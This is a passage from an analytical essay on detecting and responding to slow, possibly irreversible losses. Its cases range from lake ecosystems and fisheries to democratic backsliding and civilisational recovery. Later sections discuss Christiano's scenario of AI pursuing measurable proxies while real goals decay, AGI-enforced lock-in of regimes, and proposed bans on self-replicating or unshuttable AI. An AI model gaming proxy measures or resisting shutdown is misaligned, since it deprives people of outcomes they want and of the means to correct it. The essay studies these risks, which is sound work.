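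Most ecosystems have no comparison lake, so researchers often test the indicators on old records of systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can mislead them. They simulated an animal population that recovers above a certain size and dies out below it. Conditions never changed, so the population was not approaching a tipping point, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed by chance.

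In the period before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise than in a random sample of the simulations. A population that dies out by chance first has to move unusually far from its normal size, and that movement looks like slow recovery. These rises were false alarms even though a collapse followed, because at the time the population was still much more likely to return to normal than to die out.

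The fallacy is named after a mistake made in court. A prosecutor shows that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match a description, and wrongly concludes that a person who matches it is very unlikely to be innocent. In a large city, several innocent people may match. Similarly, researchers who select chance collapses from a long historical record will find apparent warnings that would have been useless for prediction.

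False alarms matter more when real dangers are rare. If 5 of 100 lakes are approaching a tipping point, and an indicator detects 80% of these but also gives an alarm for 20% of the healthy ones, it will correctly identify 4 lakes and wrongly identify 19, so only about one alarm in six will be right. Managers can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but they will then miss more lakes that are in danger. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* finds that both kinds of error can be severe for common indicators, even under favourable assumptions.

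Some systems routinely give false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always produce early warning signals but have no critical transition. Ordinary changes can also cause false alarms. Scheffer and colleagues mention that a fall in temperature can slow a system's recovery without bringing it nearer to a tipping point.

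O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few shifts of the kind that the theory describes, and most indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance. These findings are consistent with the experiments, in which researchers chose the lake, the pressure and the timing, but they suggest that the experiments overstate what a manager with ordinary records could detect.

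Recent work makes more modest claims for these indicators. The 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* concludes that they are not sufficient by themselves, because other mechanisms can produce statistically identical patterns. It recommends combining several indicators with knowledge of how the system works, and treating a signal as a reason to investigate further. For fisheries, another 2026 study, *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, identifies a different warning sign, a sudden fall in productivity, which is roughly how fast a stock produces new fish. Productivity can fall while many fish remain, so a manager who counted only the fish would miss the change, and even one who detected it might have little time to act.

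### A warning without a date

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that nobody can reliably calculate from historical data when such a system will tip. Researchers might try to estimate the date by extending the trend in a system's loss of stability. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen did this in 2023 for the Atlantic overturning circulation and obtained a date around the middle of this century.

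They first tested three prediction methods on artificial data from a system that could not tip. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date every time, another did so in about three quarters of cases, and the third in about half. All three tend to give a date because they assume that a tipping point exists.

Direct measurements of the real circulation do not go back far enough, so researchers also rely on sea temperatures, which reflect the strength of the currents only roughly. Early temperature records have large gaps, which different research groups fill in different ways. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' method to three versions of the records, the estimated tipping dates ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s. With other temperature patterns, some dates fell after 4700. Once they allowed for uncertainty in the observations, the estimates ranged from 2050 to never.

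Ben-Yami and colleagues think the evidence from early warning signals that the circulation has become less stable still holds when they allow for the same uncertainties, because detecting a change requires fewer assumptions than extending it into the future. People could therefore have good reason to believe that the danger has grown without knowing whether they have thirty years left or a thousand. Even if they knew the correct tipping date, they would still not know when it becomes too late, because a system can sometimes cross a tipping point and return.

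### Growing used to the decline

Carpenter and colleagues could compare their lake with the one beside it, but people judging a slow decline usually have to compare the present with what they remember. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of researchers treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. Each generation starts with smaller stocks than the last, so nobody perceives the whole loss.

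If a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year and a career lasts 25 years, each generation sees a decline of about 40%, which is serious but perhaps not alarming. After four generations, 87% of the fish are gone.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. On their best days, some of the oldest had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the youngest had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had once been common there. Older fishers have had more chances of an exceptional day, but that could hardly explain the whole difference in best catches.

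Interviews alone cannot prove that a baseline has shifted, since older people may remember the past as better than it was. Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore proposed in 2009 that researchers first establish from independent records that the environment changed. They also distinguished generational amnesia, in which young people never learn what the past was like, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they experienced.

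Baselines can shift within a few years. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) compared local temperatures in the United States with more than two billion social media posts. People commented less on unusual temperatures after repeated exposure, and seemed to judge the weather against roughly the previous two to eight years. Those temperatures still worsened the mood of their posts, which suggests that people had stopped finding the weather remarkable without adapting to it. To someone whose baseline is five years old, something that declines by 2% a year will seem about 10% below normal, however long the decline continues.

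Slow loss is hard to notice when people compare each year with the last few, because they have no fixed reference. Writers often compare this to a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, but the story is false as biology. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported in 1869 that an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached about 25 °C, and that only a frog without a brain stayed. The intact frog had a fixed reference because it responded to the temperature itself.

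Showing people a clear marker of a slow loss may help them notice it, but may also make the loss seem more abrupt than it is. In experiments by Grace Liu and colleagues (2025), some people saw a graph of gradually rising winter temperatures, while others saw whether a town's lake had frozen each winter. The second group judged the effect of climate change to be greater, partly because they perceived a sudden shift in what was a gradual trend.

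### From lakes to societies

People may also notice a decline without agreeing that something has gone wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay about AI, Paul Christiano remarks that there may be no discrete point at which a consensus recognises such a failure. He imagines that AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, but much less good at achieving what those measures stand for. For instance, official crime figures could keep improving because people have stopped reporting crimes.

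In this scenario, many people have a vague sense that things are going badly, but they are also becoming richer, and experts disagree about whether the situation is good or bad. Calls for reform are common but poorly directed. Everyone has access to the evidence but can interpret it in more than one way, whereas in Greaves's *Secret lock-in* a few people hide the decisive fact. Christiano's story is plausible, but he gives no data on how likely it is. It does identify a problem that does not arise with lakes. Companies and governments can influence the figures by which people judge them, while algae cannot change how researchers measure chlorophyll.

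Financial markets are among the few social systems with long, frequent records. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that prices became more variable before every known crash it examined, but did not find the slower recovery that the theory of tipping points predicts. Seven other strong rises in variability were not followed by a crash, and the rises did not indicate when a crash would come. Traders might still find rising variability useful as a warning, but it has a different cause in markets than in lakes, so its success in one is weak evidence that it will work in the other.

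Nobody has frequent measurements, or even an agreed unit, for most of what matters to humanity's long-term potential, such as the strength of institutions or the ability to replace a government. There is also no second civilisation to compare ours with. Comparing countries partly helps, but they trade with and imitate one another, so a decline that affects all of them will not show up as a difference between them. Climate scientists also have only one Atlantic circulation to study, but they at least know physical laws that limit what the currents can do.

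The idea that slow recovery indicates weakness may transfer better than the statistics. If a company repeated its trial without AI every year, and restoring the work took four days one year and nine the next, the change would be worth investigating. A fast recovery would be less reassuring than it seems, because outside help may have caused it. Scheffer and colleagues point out that in closely connected systems, neighbouring parts quickly repair local damage until stress reaches a level at which they all fail together. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from repeated storms and seemed highly resilient, but they collapsed across the region in the 1980s after a disease killed sea urchins.

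## How recoverable past losses have been, and what could end recovery

The Caribbean reefs recovered from many storms before they collapsed, so past recoveries alone don't show that a system will recover again. Human societies have also recovered from severe losses. Countries have removed dictators, and survivors have rebuilt after wars and plagues. Whether people could reverse the next loss depends on what made the earlier ones reversible and whether those conditions could disappear.

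### Turning back from autocracy

The best data concern political decline. The V-Dem Institute scores countries' electoral democracy each year from 0 to 1, based on factors such as whether elections are fair and people can speak and organise freely. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to find every substantial movement towards autocracy since 1900, defined as a decline that begins with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and adds up to at least 0.10. It counts a decline as reversed if a substantial rise starts within five years of the end of the fall, and as fully reversed if the final score is less than 0.10 below the score before the fall.

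By 2022, 204 such movements had ended, and 98 of them (48%) had led to a reversal. Another 40 were still going on, and counting all of those as failures lowers the share to 40%. The published version of the study (2025), with data up to 2023, has 102 reversals and a share of 52%, or 73% for the last 30 years. According to Jezebel's *Study: Don't Give Up Hope*, 70 of the 102 reversals brought the country back to about its earlier level of democracy, 22 left it more democratic than before, and ten were partial.

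These figures count only quick recoveries. A 1966 coup cut Argentina's score from 0.52 to 0.10, and elections in 1973 helped raise it to 0.57, which Nord and colleagues count as a reversal. The military seized power again in 1976 and gave it up in 1983. That recovery began six years after the decline ended, so it fails the five-year rule even though democracy returned. Chile under Pinochet and the Philippines under Marcos also count as failures, though both countries later became democracies again. The share of declines that countries eventually undid must therefore be higher than 52%.

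Some of the reversals depended on outsiders. The number of countries going through a reversal rose from 1 in 1928 to 13 in 1944, largely because Nazi Germany and its allies occupied European countries that regained their democracy after liberation. The Dutch in 1942, for example, depended mostly on others to free them.

V-Dem's *U-turns* (2025), a policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, comes close to identifying a point of no return. It reports that no democracy that broke down has regained its former level after a decline of more than ten years, with Bolivia as a possible exception, and concludes that reversal after a decade is "close to impossible". Recovery may well get harder with time, as rulers fill courts and ministries with supporters. But the same pattern could appear even if no country's prospects got worse. Suppose 50 countries each have a 20% chance of recovering in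 any year, and 50 others have a 2% chance. About 11% recover in the first year. After ten years, most of the first group have recovered, so the countries left are mainly those that had a 2% chance from the start, and the yearly recovery rate has fallen to about 4%.

Hungary is now a test of the ten-year rule. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes how Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed for sixteen years and used a two-thirds majority in parliament to build a system meant to outlast it. Voters still removed Fidesz from power in April 2026. The winners also hold more than two-thirds of the seats, which gives them unusual power to dismantle that system, and they have already closed an office that Fidesz had set up to intimidate independent organisations. Carothers was writing four months after they took office, which was too early to know whether Hungary will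 regain its former level of democracy.

Many democratic recoveries have been short. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined whether countries that had returned to democracy kept their regained level for at least five years. Before 1994, about 82% did. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have, roughly one case in ten, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. They also object that 36 of the 68 full recoveries up to 2022 began and ended in countries that were not democracies.

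Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, studied a narrower group, the 25 countries where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990. Only four have regained their original level, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Yet Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as one of their main examples of failed repair. Its voters elected a president in 2015 to undo authoritarian rule, but loyalists of the old regime kept their posts, and in 2018 the new president tried to make the former ruler prime minister. The two teams assess different years by different standards. Neither result contradicts the 52%, which also covers coups, foreign occupations and declines within autocracies.

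Bianchi and colleagues warn that each authoritarian episode may reduce a country's chance of recovering from the next. Repressive laws and partisan judges outlast the government that introduced them, and new leaders are tempted to keep the powers they inherit. A country that swings in and out of authoritarian rule resembles what Heitzig and colleagues call an eddy, where people can repeatedly restore acceptable conditions but never keep them. If every swing also weakened the courts and parties that made the last recovery possible, the country would eventually be unable to recover. This is a plausible form of gradual loss, but Bianchi and colleagues have not measured it.

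Democratic decline would be more serious if it happened in many countries at once, since there would be fewer neighbours to help. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025 and 18 moving towards democracy. In 2005, 12 were moving towards autocracy and 27 towards democracy.

### Rebuilding after a collapse

No global civilisation has ever collapsed, so estimates of recovery rest mostly on reasoning about what survivors could do. Recovery would require some people to survive, their numbers to grow, and their descendants to rebuild science and industry. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has mainly studied the first step, asking whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She sets aside the chance of permanent technological stagnation, which could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody else died early.

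In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez is fairly optimistic that humanity would survive a global catastrophe. Her reasons include that disasters strike unevenly and would leave some regions largely unharmed, and that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population.

Survivors of a catastrophe are less likely to all die out if they are scattered in separate groups. If there are 80 groups, and each has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9<sup>80</sup>, or about 1 in 4,600. This assumes that their fates are independent, but a long nuclear winter or a lasting epidemic would threaten all of them at once. A 1% chance of conditions that no group could survive would matter far more than the 1 in 4,600.

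A population can also take a long time to grow back. At 1% growth a year, 300 people would become a million in about 815 years and a billion in about 1,500 years. At 0.1% a year, reaching a billion would take about 15,000 years. Both periods are short compared with the billion years that Bostrom imagines for humanity, but a second disaster could strike before recovery is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that would drive a weakened humanity extinct. The risk would be about 14% over the faster recovery to a billion and about 78% over the slower one. The real risk would fall as the population grew and spread, so the early centuries would be the most dangerous.

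Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrial societies, including books, scrap metal and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible, but less coal and oil within easy reach. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considers recovery likely but treats the depletion of easily accessible fossil fuels as a serious threat to it. The scientist Lewis Dartnell judged in a 2015 essay that industrialising again without these fuels would be "at a minimum, very difficult". Wood, charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal, though probably on a smaller scale and at a slower pace. Slower growth would expose people to a second disaster for longer, and a second disaster would slow growth further.

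Even if humanity is likely to recover from any one collapse, it may not recover from several. If the chance of recovery were 90% each time, humanity would have a 66% chance of recovering from four collapses. If each rebuilding used up resources and lowered the next chance by ten percentage points, the chance of recovering from all four would be about 30% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). In that case, the historical record after the third recovery would show three successes, even though the chance of recovering from the next collapse would have fallen to 60%.

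There is little evidence behind such estimates. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, says that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. Later estimates are not always independent of Rodriguez's. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, for example, combines forecasts of how many people various disasters would kill with Rodriguez's guesses about what would follow.

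Past collapses are a partial guide to whether civilisation could recover from a future one. P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse* describes a book whose contributors find that many mechanisms of collapse have stayed the same throughout history. The conditions for recovery may have changed more. When Roman rule ended in western Europe, the eastern empire continued for another thousand years, and scholars there and in the Islamic world kept copying and extending Greek science. A worldwide collapse might leave no society able to preserve knowledge in this way.

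### Why earlier losses did not last

Four conditions account for much of the recovery in these cases: rulers die, rivals survive elsewhere, regimes depend on many people's cooperation, and people hold knowledge in many places. Each condition already has limits, and future technology could weaken all four.

The economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) stresses the importance of succession. The Soviet and Chinese regimes survived famine and mass terror, but new leaders relaxed control after Stalin and Mao died. Each ruler's death gives a regime's insiders a chance to change course, though North Korea's three generations of rulers show that reform is not guaranteed. Much longer lives would make those chances rarer, and a ruler who could not die of old age, or a machine that ruled in a dead founder's name, might remove them.

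Rivals can defeat a regime, shelter its exiles or let its people see that life is better elsewhere. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His guess fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decline, and rose to 25% if only one remained. Caplan acknowledged that these numbers were judgements, but the gap between them shows how much his argument depends on rivals. But rivals do not always help. Nord and colleagues found that countries reversed only 42% of their declines in democracy before 1994, and suggest that the great powers of the Cold War propped up friendly autocrats.

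One state might outgrow the others without conquering them. *How to make the future better* describes how a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim unowned resources in the solar system, which might include a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. A lead of that size could become permanent. Space could also preserve rivals if settlements were too far apart to attack easily, so the effect of expanding into space depends partly on who gets there first and whether others can follow.

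Zambia's president had been restricting freedom of speech and assembly, but the opposition organised quietly and in 2021 won an election that few expected it to win. The president depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and they let the result stand. Automating the police and administration could remove this dependence on human cooperation, and under gradual disempowerment that could happen without any dictator planning it.

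Knowledge is the hardest of the four to eliminate, because a single library or workshop may be enough to start again. But many modern skills exist only in large teams with special equipment, so survivors might have the instructions for making a computer chip and still be unable to follow them. A world regime could also try to control every archive. Cheap, durable copies can preserve the regime's official doctrine as well as the history it bans.

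In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a longer list of ways the future could become fixed: institutions enforced by AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost any task at least as well as people), a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. Most of these would weaken one of the four conditions. The last two could instead change what people want. If a regime could design its citizens to be content with it, they might never wish to overthrow it, even if they had the means.

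### How long a regime could last

A common objection is that later events will eventually erase the effects of anything people do now. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, notes that people often make an exception for extinction. A regime could be another exception only if it were extraordinarily secure, because small yearly risks add up, as they do in the machine world. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a total risk of ending below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. A regime that never had to replace its leaders would still fall far short if it faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of civil war each year.

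Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make this kind of stability technically feasible. People could use AGI to preserve detailed statements of many different values and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The preservation step relies on error correction, which computers already use. Suppose a machine stores three copies of every digit and regularly replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one in a million chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that two fail together is about 3 in a trillion. With five copies, three would have to fail together, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. Human institutions cannot do this, because each generation of officials has to learn the rules and may understand them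 differently. An AI-run institution could store an exact copy of an early AI official and restart it centuries later to judge whether its successors had departed from the founders' aims.

Error correction assumes that faults are independent, but a flaw in the original design, or a weakness that an attacker could exploit, would be in every copy. Error correction also preserves badly written rules. If the founders told the machines to protect "citizens" and never considered whether digital minds could be citizens, the machines would have to interpret the rule when the case arose.

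A regime's aims can drift as it interprets them. It has to learn in order to handle new situations well, but learning may change how it reads its aims. Restarting an old copy helps only if the copy can understand a world that has changed a great deal, and teaching it about that world might change its judgement too.

Internal conflict would be less of a danger if all the enforcers shared the same goals, but that is a large assumption. Riedel's whole argument in *Value lock-in notes* (2021) depends on the existence of AGI with stable goals. If nobody learns how to build such AGI, a dictator's automated army could turn against the dictator. The result might be a lock-in of different values, or a struggle that no side could settle permanently.

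Copies in many places could protect the institution from an earthquake or asteroid, but would not protect it from a rival of similar strength, so the argument depends on there being a dominant power. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel defines values as locked in if an AGI with stable values is the single highest decision-maker in the world. A world divided among several such systems could still be very stable, but its stability would depend on how they dealt with one another.

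In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. He calls the earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes the lack of a detailed technical report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied much of the missing detail. Their case that lock-in is feasible seems fairly strong if stable goals and dominance are possible, but it does not show that anyone will achieve both, or get the design right while mistakes can still be corrected. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that the mechanisms on the list will arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive, but is not very confident of this.

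### Losses that nobody could record

The historical record cannot include the most informative loss, human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it. Historians will therefore find an unbroken run of survival whether the danger has been small or large. Philosophers dispute how much reassurance people should take from having survived. Humanity's survival is a different kind of evidence from a factory's thousand days without an accident, because an inspector could still have visited the factory if it had burned down.

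Near misses are less affected by this problem. The officers on the submarine B-59 came close to launching a nuclear torpedo, and some of them lived to describe it. Counting such events gives some evidence of how often survival has depended on luck, although some remain secret and nobody knows how many would have led to a full-scale war.

Smaller permanent losses also leave a record, because other people survive to write it. For instance, whole communities have vanished from islands that others later resettled. These cases are evidence that a human group can lose everything, but we can't use them to estimate how often the whole species would recover, because outsiders resettled the islands.

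The political data have a similar gap. All 102 reversals took place in a world with several independent states, mortal rulers, and human soldiers and officials, so the 52% average is a poor guide to how often people would overthrow a world government with automated enforcement.

More years of data would not quickly show whether a regime is permanent. If a permanent regime took power tomorrow, V-Dem's researchers would probably still classify the decline five years from now as one whose outcome was unknown.

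## How to act when the boundary is unknown

People usually have to decide how much risk to take before anyone can show that a loss is permanent. The best policy depends on what they know about the boundary. Suppose a fish stock never recovers once it falls below 1,000 tonnes. Surveys can be wrong by up to 200 tonnes, and the stock shrinks by 50 tonnes a year during the four years it takes to close the fishery. Managers who know this can set a firm limit with a 400-tonne margin and start the closure when a survey shows 1,400 tonnes.

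If there is no boundary, and every tonne lost makes recovery slightly less likely, 1,400 tonnes has no special importance. The managers should weigh the benefit of each further catch against how much it reduces the chance of recovery.

Now suppose there is a boundary, equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 tonnes. Each 10 tonnes lost within that range adds one percentage point to the chance of collapse, so the managers face much the same calculation as in a steady decline. But they may later learn where the boundary is, which helps only if they have not already crossed it, so they have a reason to keep their options open.

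They also have a reason to shorten their reaction time, because a fast response helps wherever the boundary turns out to be. For example, a government might have to finish a rescue programme before a deadline that is equally likely to fall anywhere between year 10 and year 30. Starting in year 8, it would have a 50% chance of finishing in time if the work took 12 years and an 80% chance if it took six. Research that narrowed the estimate of the deadline to between years 15 and 25 would leave the 12-year programme's chance at 50%, unless the findings led the government to start sooner.

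### The value of waiting to learn

In the 1970s, economists worked out the case for keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's work from the same year studied choices that people can postpone but cannot undo, such as developing wild land. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

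Suppose a government can drain a wetland for a payoff of 12 now or 10 in the next period. Keeping the wetland permanently is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0. If the government will learn nothing before the next period, waiting is worth 10, because draining then and keeping the wetland each have an expected value of 10. Draining now is worth 12, so the government should do that.

If the government will learn the wetland's value before the next period, it can wait, then keep the wetland if it is worth 20 or drain it for 10 if it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth 15 on average, more than the certain 12 from draining now, so the government should wait. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes the quasi-option value from the net advantage of waiting. The quasi-option value is 5, because the chance to learn raises the value of waiting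 from 10 to 15. The net advantage of waiting over draining now is 3, the difference between 15 and 12.

Learning also lowers the confidence the government needs. Keeping the wetland without learning more makes sense only if the chance that it is valuable exceeds 60%, but waiting to learn makes sense above 20%. In the original example, a study would have to identify the wetland's value correctly more than 70% of the time to be worth waiting for. Many early warning signals have predicted collapses in ordinary lake records no better than chance, so they would not justify waiting.

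The result is simplest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. For example, a village that would otherwise go hungry this year could reasonably drain the wetland, whatever it might learn next year.

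A more general objection is that delay can also be irreversible, because the option it is meant to preserve may disappear in the meantime. If there is more than a 20% chance that the wetland will be lost during the wait, with nothing gained from it, waiting is worth less than 12 and the government should drain the wetland now. In climate policy, both acting and waiting are irreversible, since a country cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions or the years it loses by waiting.

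Advice to keep options open can favour either caution or action, depending on which loss would be harder to undo and how much people would learn in the meantime. For example, companies could resume work after a pause in AI development, but a country that paused alone might lose a lead it could never regain.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Keeping an option open is harder when many parties have to contribute. In theory, a known threshold helps them cooperate. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know where a bad enough disaster begins, each has an interest in doing its share as long as the others do theirs, so the threat of disaster enforces the agreement. If countries are too uncertain about where the threshold is, each does better by leaving the effort to others, and together they may cross it even though none wanted to.

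An early test, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that people still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but not when they were unsure what point would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty it takes to make cooperation break down.

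In the experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount they would contribute themselves, but neither was binding.

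With a threshold of 150 chips, the group had to buy all 100 cheap chips and 50 expensive ones. Students who split these purchases equally each ended with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought anything. In the other versions, the computer chose the threshold at random from a range after everyone had bought their chips. Each version had ten groups.

| Threshold (chips) | Expected loss that one more chip prevents for its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
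|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The second column shows where cooperation should break down. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so it is worth buying only if it prevents an expected loss of at least €0.95. In a range of 10 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. In a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75. Buying therefore stops being worthwhile when the range exceeds about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95), and the students behaved much as this calculation predicts. In the narrowest uncertain range, the six groups that didn't buy enough chips to be certain of avoiding the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding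 it. With a range of 20, every group suffered the loss.

Fear of crossing an uncertain threshold still made people contribute more, but not enough to prevent disaster. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg compared the widest range of possible thresholds with a version in which there was no disaster and more chips brought more benefit. Groups bought an average of 49 chips without a threshold, 77 with the uncertain one and 151 with a certain one. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do even worse when they do not know the odds of different thresholds, while others find no significant difference.

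Real negotiators might receive better information partway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with groups of six who contributed money over ten rounds. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. Nine of ten groups reached $120 when they knew the threshold, but only three of ten did when it was uncertain. When a warning after the fifth round narrowed the range to within 30% of $120, four of ten groups reached that amount, and seven did when the warning narrowed it to within 10%. With so few groups, even the larger improvement could have been due to chance.

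A later experiment with 750 people shows that knowing the threshold may not be enough. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell found that every group reached a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64% reached one that required three quarters. Other groups expected the easier threshold until they were warned halfway through that the harder one was more likely. They gave more, but only 28% to 36% reached the harder threshold, depending on how precise the warning was.

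Scientists who announce a line therefore cannot assume that governments will respect it. Governments accepted 2 °C as a limit on warming in 2009 and began discussing 1.5 °C a year later, but neither number marks a known boundary. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that do not depend on nature, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In their game, when the range of possible thresholds is widest, a player who buys an expensive chip for €1 gets back only €0.20. A fine of slightly more than €0.80 for each chip a player didn't buy would make buying worthwhile, even though nobody knew the threshold.

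A treaty limit can thus work without matching a natural boundary, as long as everyone can see when a country has broken it and expects that country to be penalized. In one respect, governments have weaker incentives than the students, who stood to lose their own money within the hour. Much of the loss from an existential catastrophe would fall on people who have not yet been born.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

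An unknown boundary also makes it hard to decide which work to do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people should do broad work early and leave most targeted work until a danger is closer, because they cannot see distant dangers clearly. He calls this "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on one method of making AI safe may find that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

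Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier people do them. Changing the direction of a field prevents more wasted effort if it happens at the start. Skills and better organisation remain useful for years, and recruits can recruit others. Money and political influence also keep their value if the danger differs from what people expected. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at once had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could have ten times the value of the same work done later.

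Ord allowed some exceptions. Early research can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the subject, and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. Some research must also proceed in stages that each depend on the one before, so adding people later cannot make up for a late start. He was least certain about this last factor.

The argument changes if the deadline is uncertain. Suppose an hour of recruiting now yields ten hours of research in 15 years. If the danger is certain to come after those 15 years, recruiting is ten times as productive as doing research now. If there is a 50% chance that it will come sooner, recruiting still yields five hours on average. But a group that only recruited would have done no research if the danger came early, and the first hours of research on a neglected problem are often the most valuable, so the group should probably divide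 its time between recruiting and research. Cotton-Barratt (2015) concludes in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else equal, uncertainty about when risks will arrive is a reason to prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early.

Research that must be done in stages is especially sensitive to the deadline. A programme with five stages of two years each takes ten years however many people join. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 8 and 20 years from now, a programme that starts today has an 83% chance of finishing in time. If it starts three years later, the chance falls to 58%.

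Ord's advice on AI relied on a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years for growth and better direction to bring their slow benefits. Twelve of those years have passed. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. By Ord's reasoning, the case for targeted work on AI is now much stronger than in 2014.

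### Red lines or continuous monitoring

Governments are now considering two kinds of AI policy that correspond to these views of the boundary. One sets fixed prohibitions, and the other tracks how much control people still have.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. It gives examples of what could be banned, without endorsing a particular list. These include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, developing systems that replicate or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, and developing systems that people could not shut down at once if they lost control. National regulators would license advanced systems, and an international body would check that countries and companies complied.

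The best argument for red lines is that they spare people from judging every small step. Governments that distrust each other may still agree on a few things none of them should do, and they can set the limits well short of where the real boundary might be. The campaign cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which totalled more than 72,000 tonnes.

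Red lines mainly fail to prevent losses that cross none of them. Gradual disempowerment might happen this way, since companies could replace most workers with AI, and governments could automate most of their administration, without breaking any of the prohibitions above. The campaign recognises a smaller version of this problem when it recommends continuous monitoring of AI systems used by children, because the harms build up and may not be visible at first.

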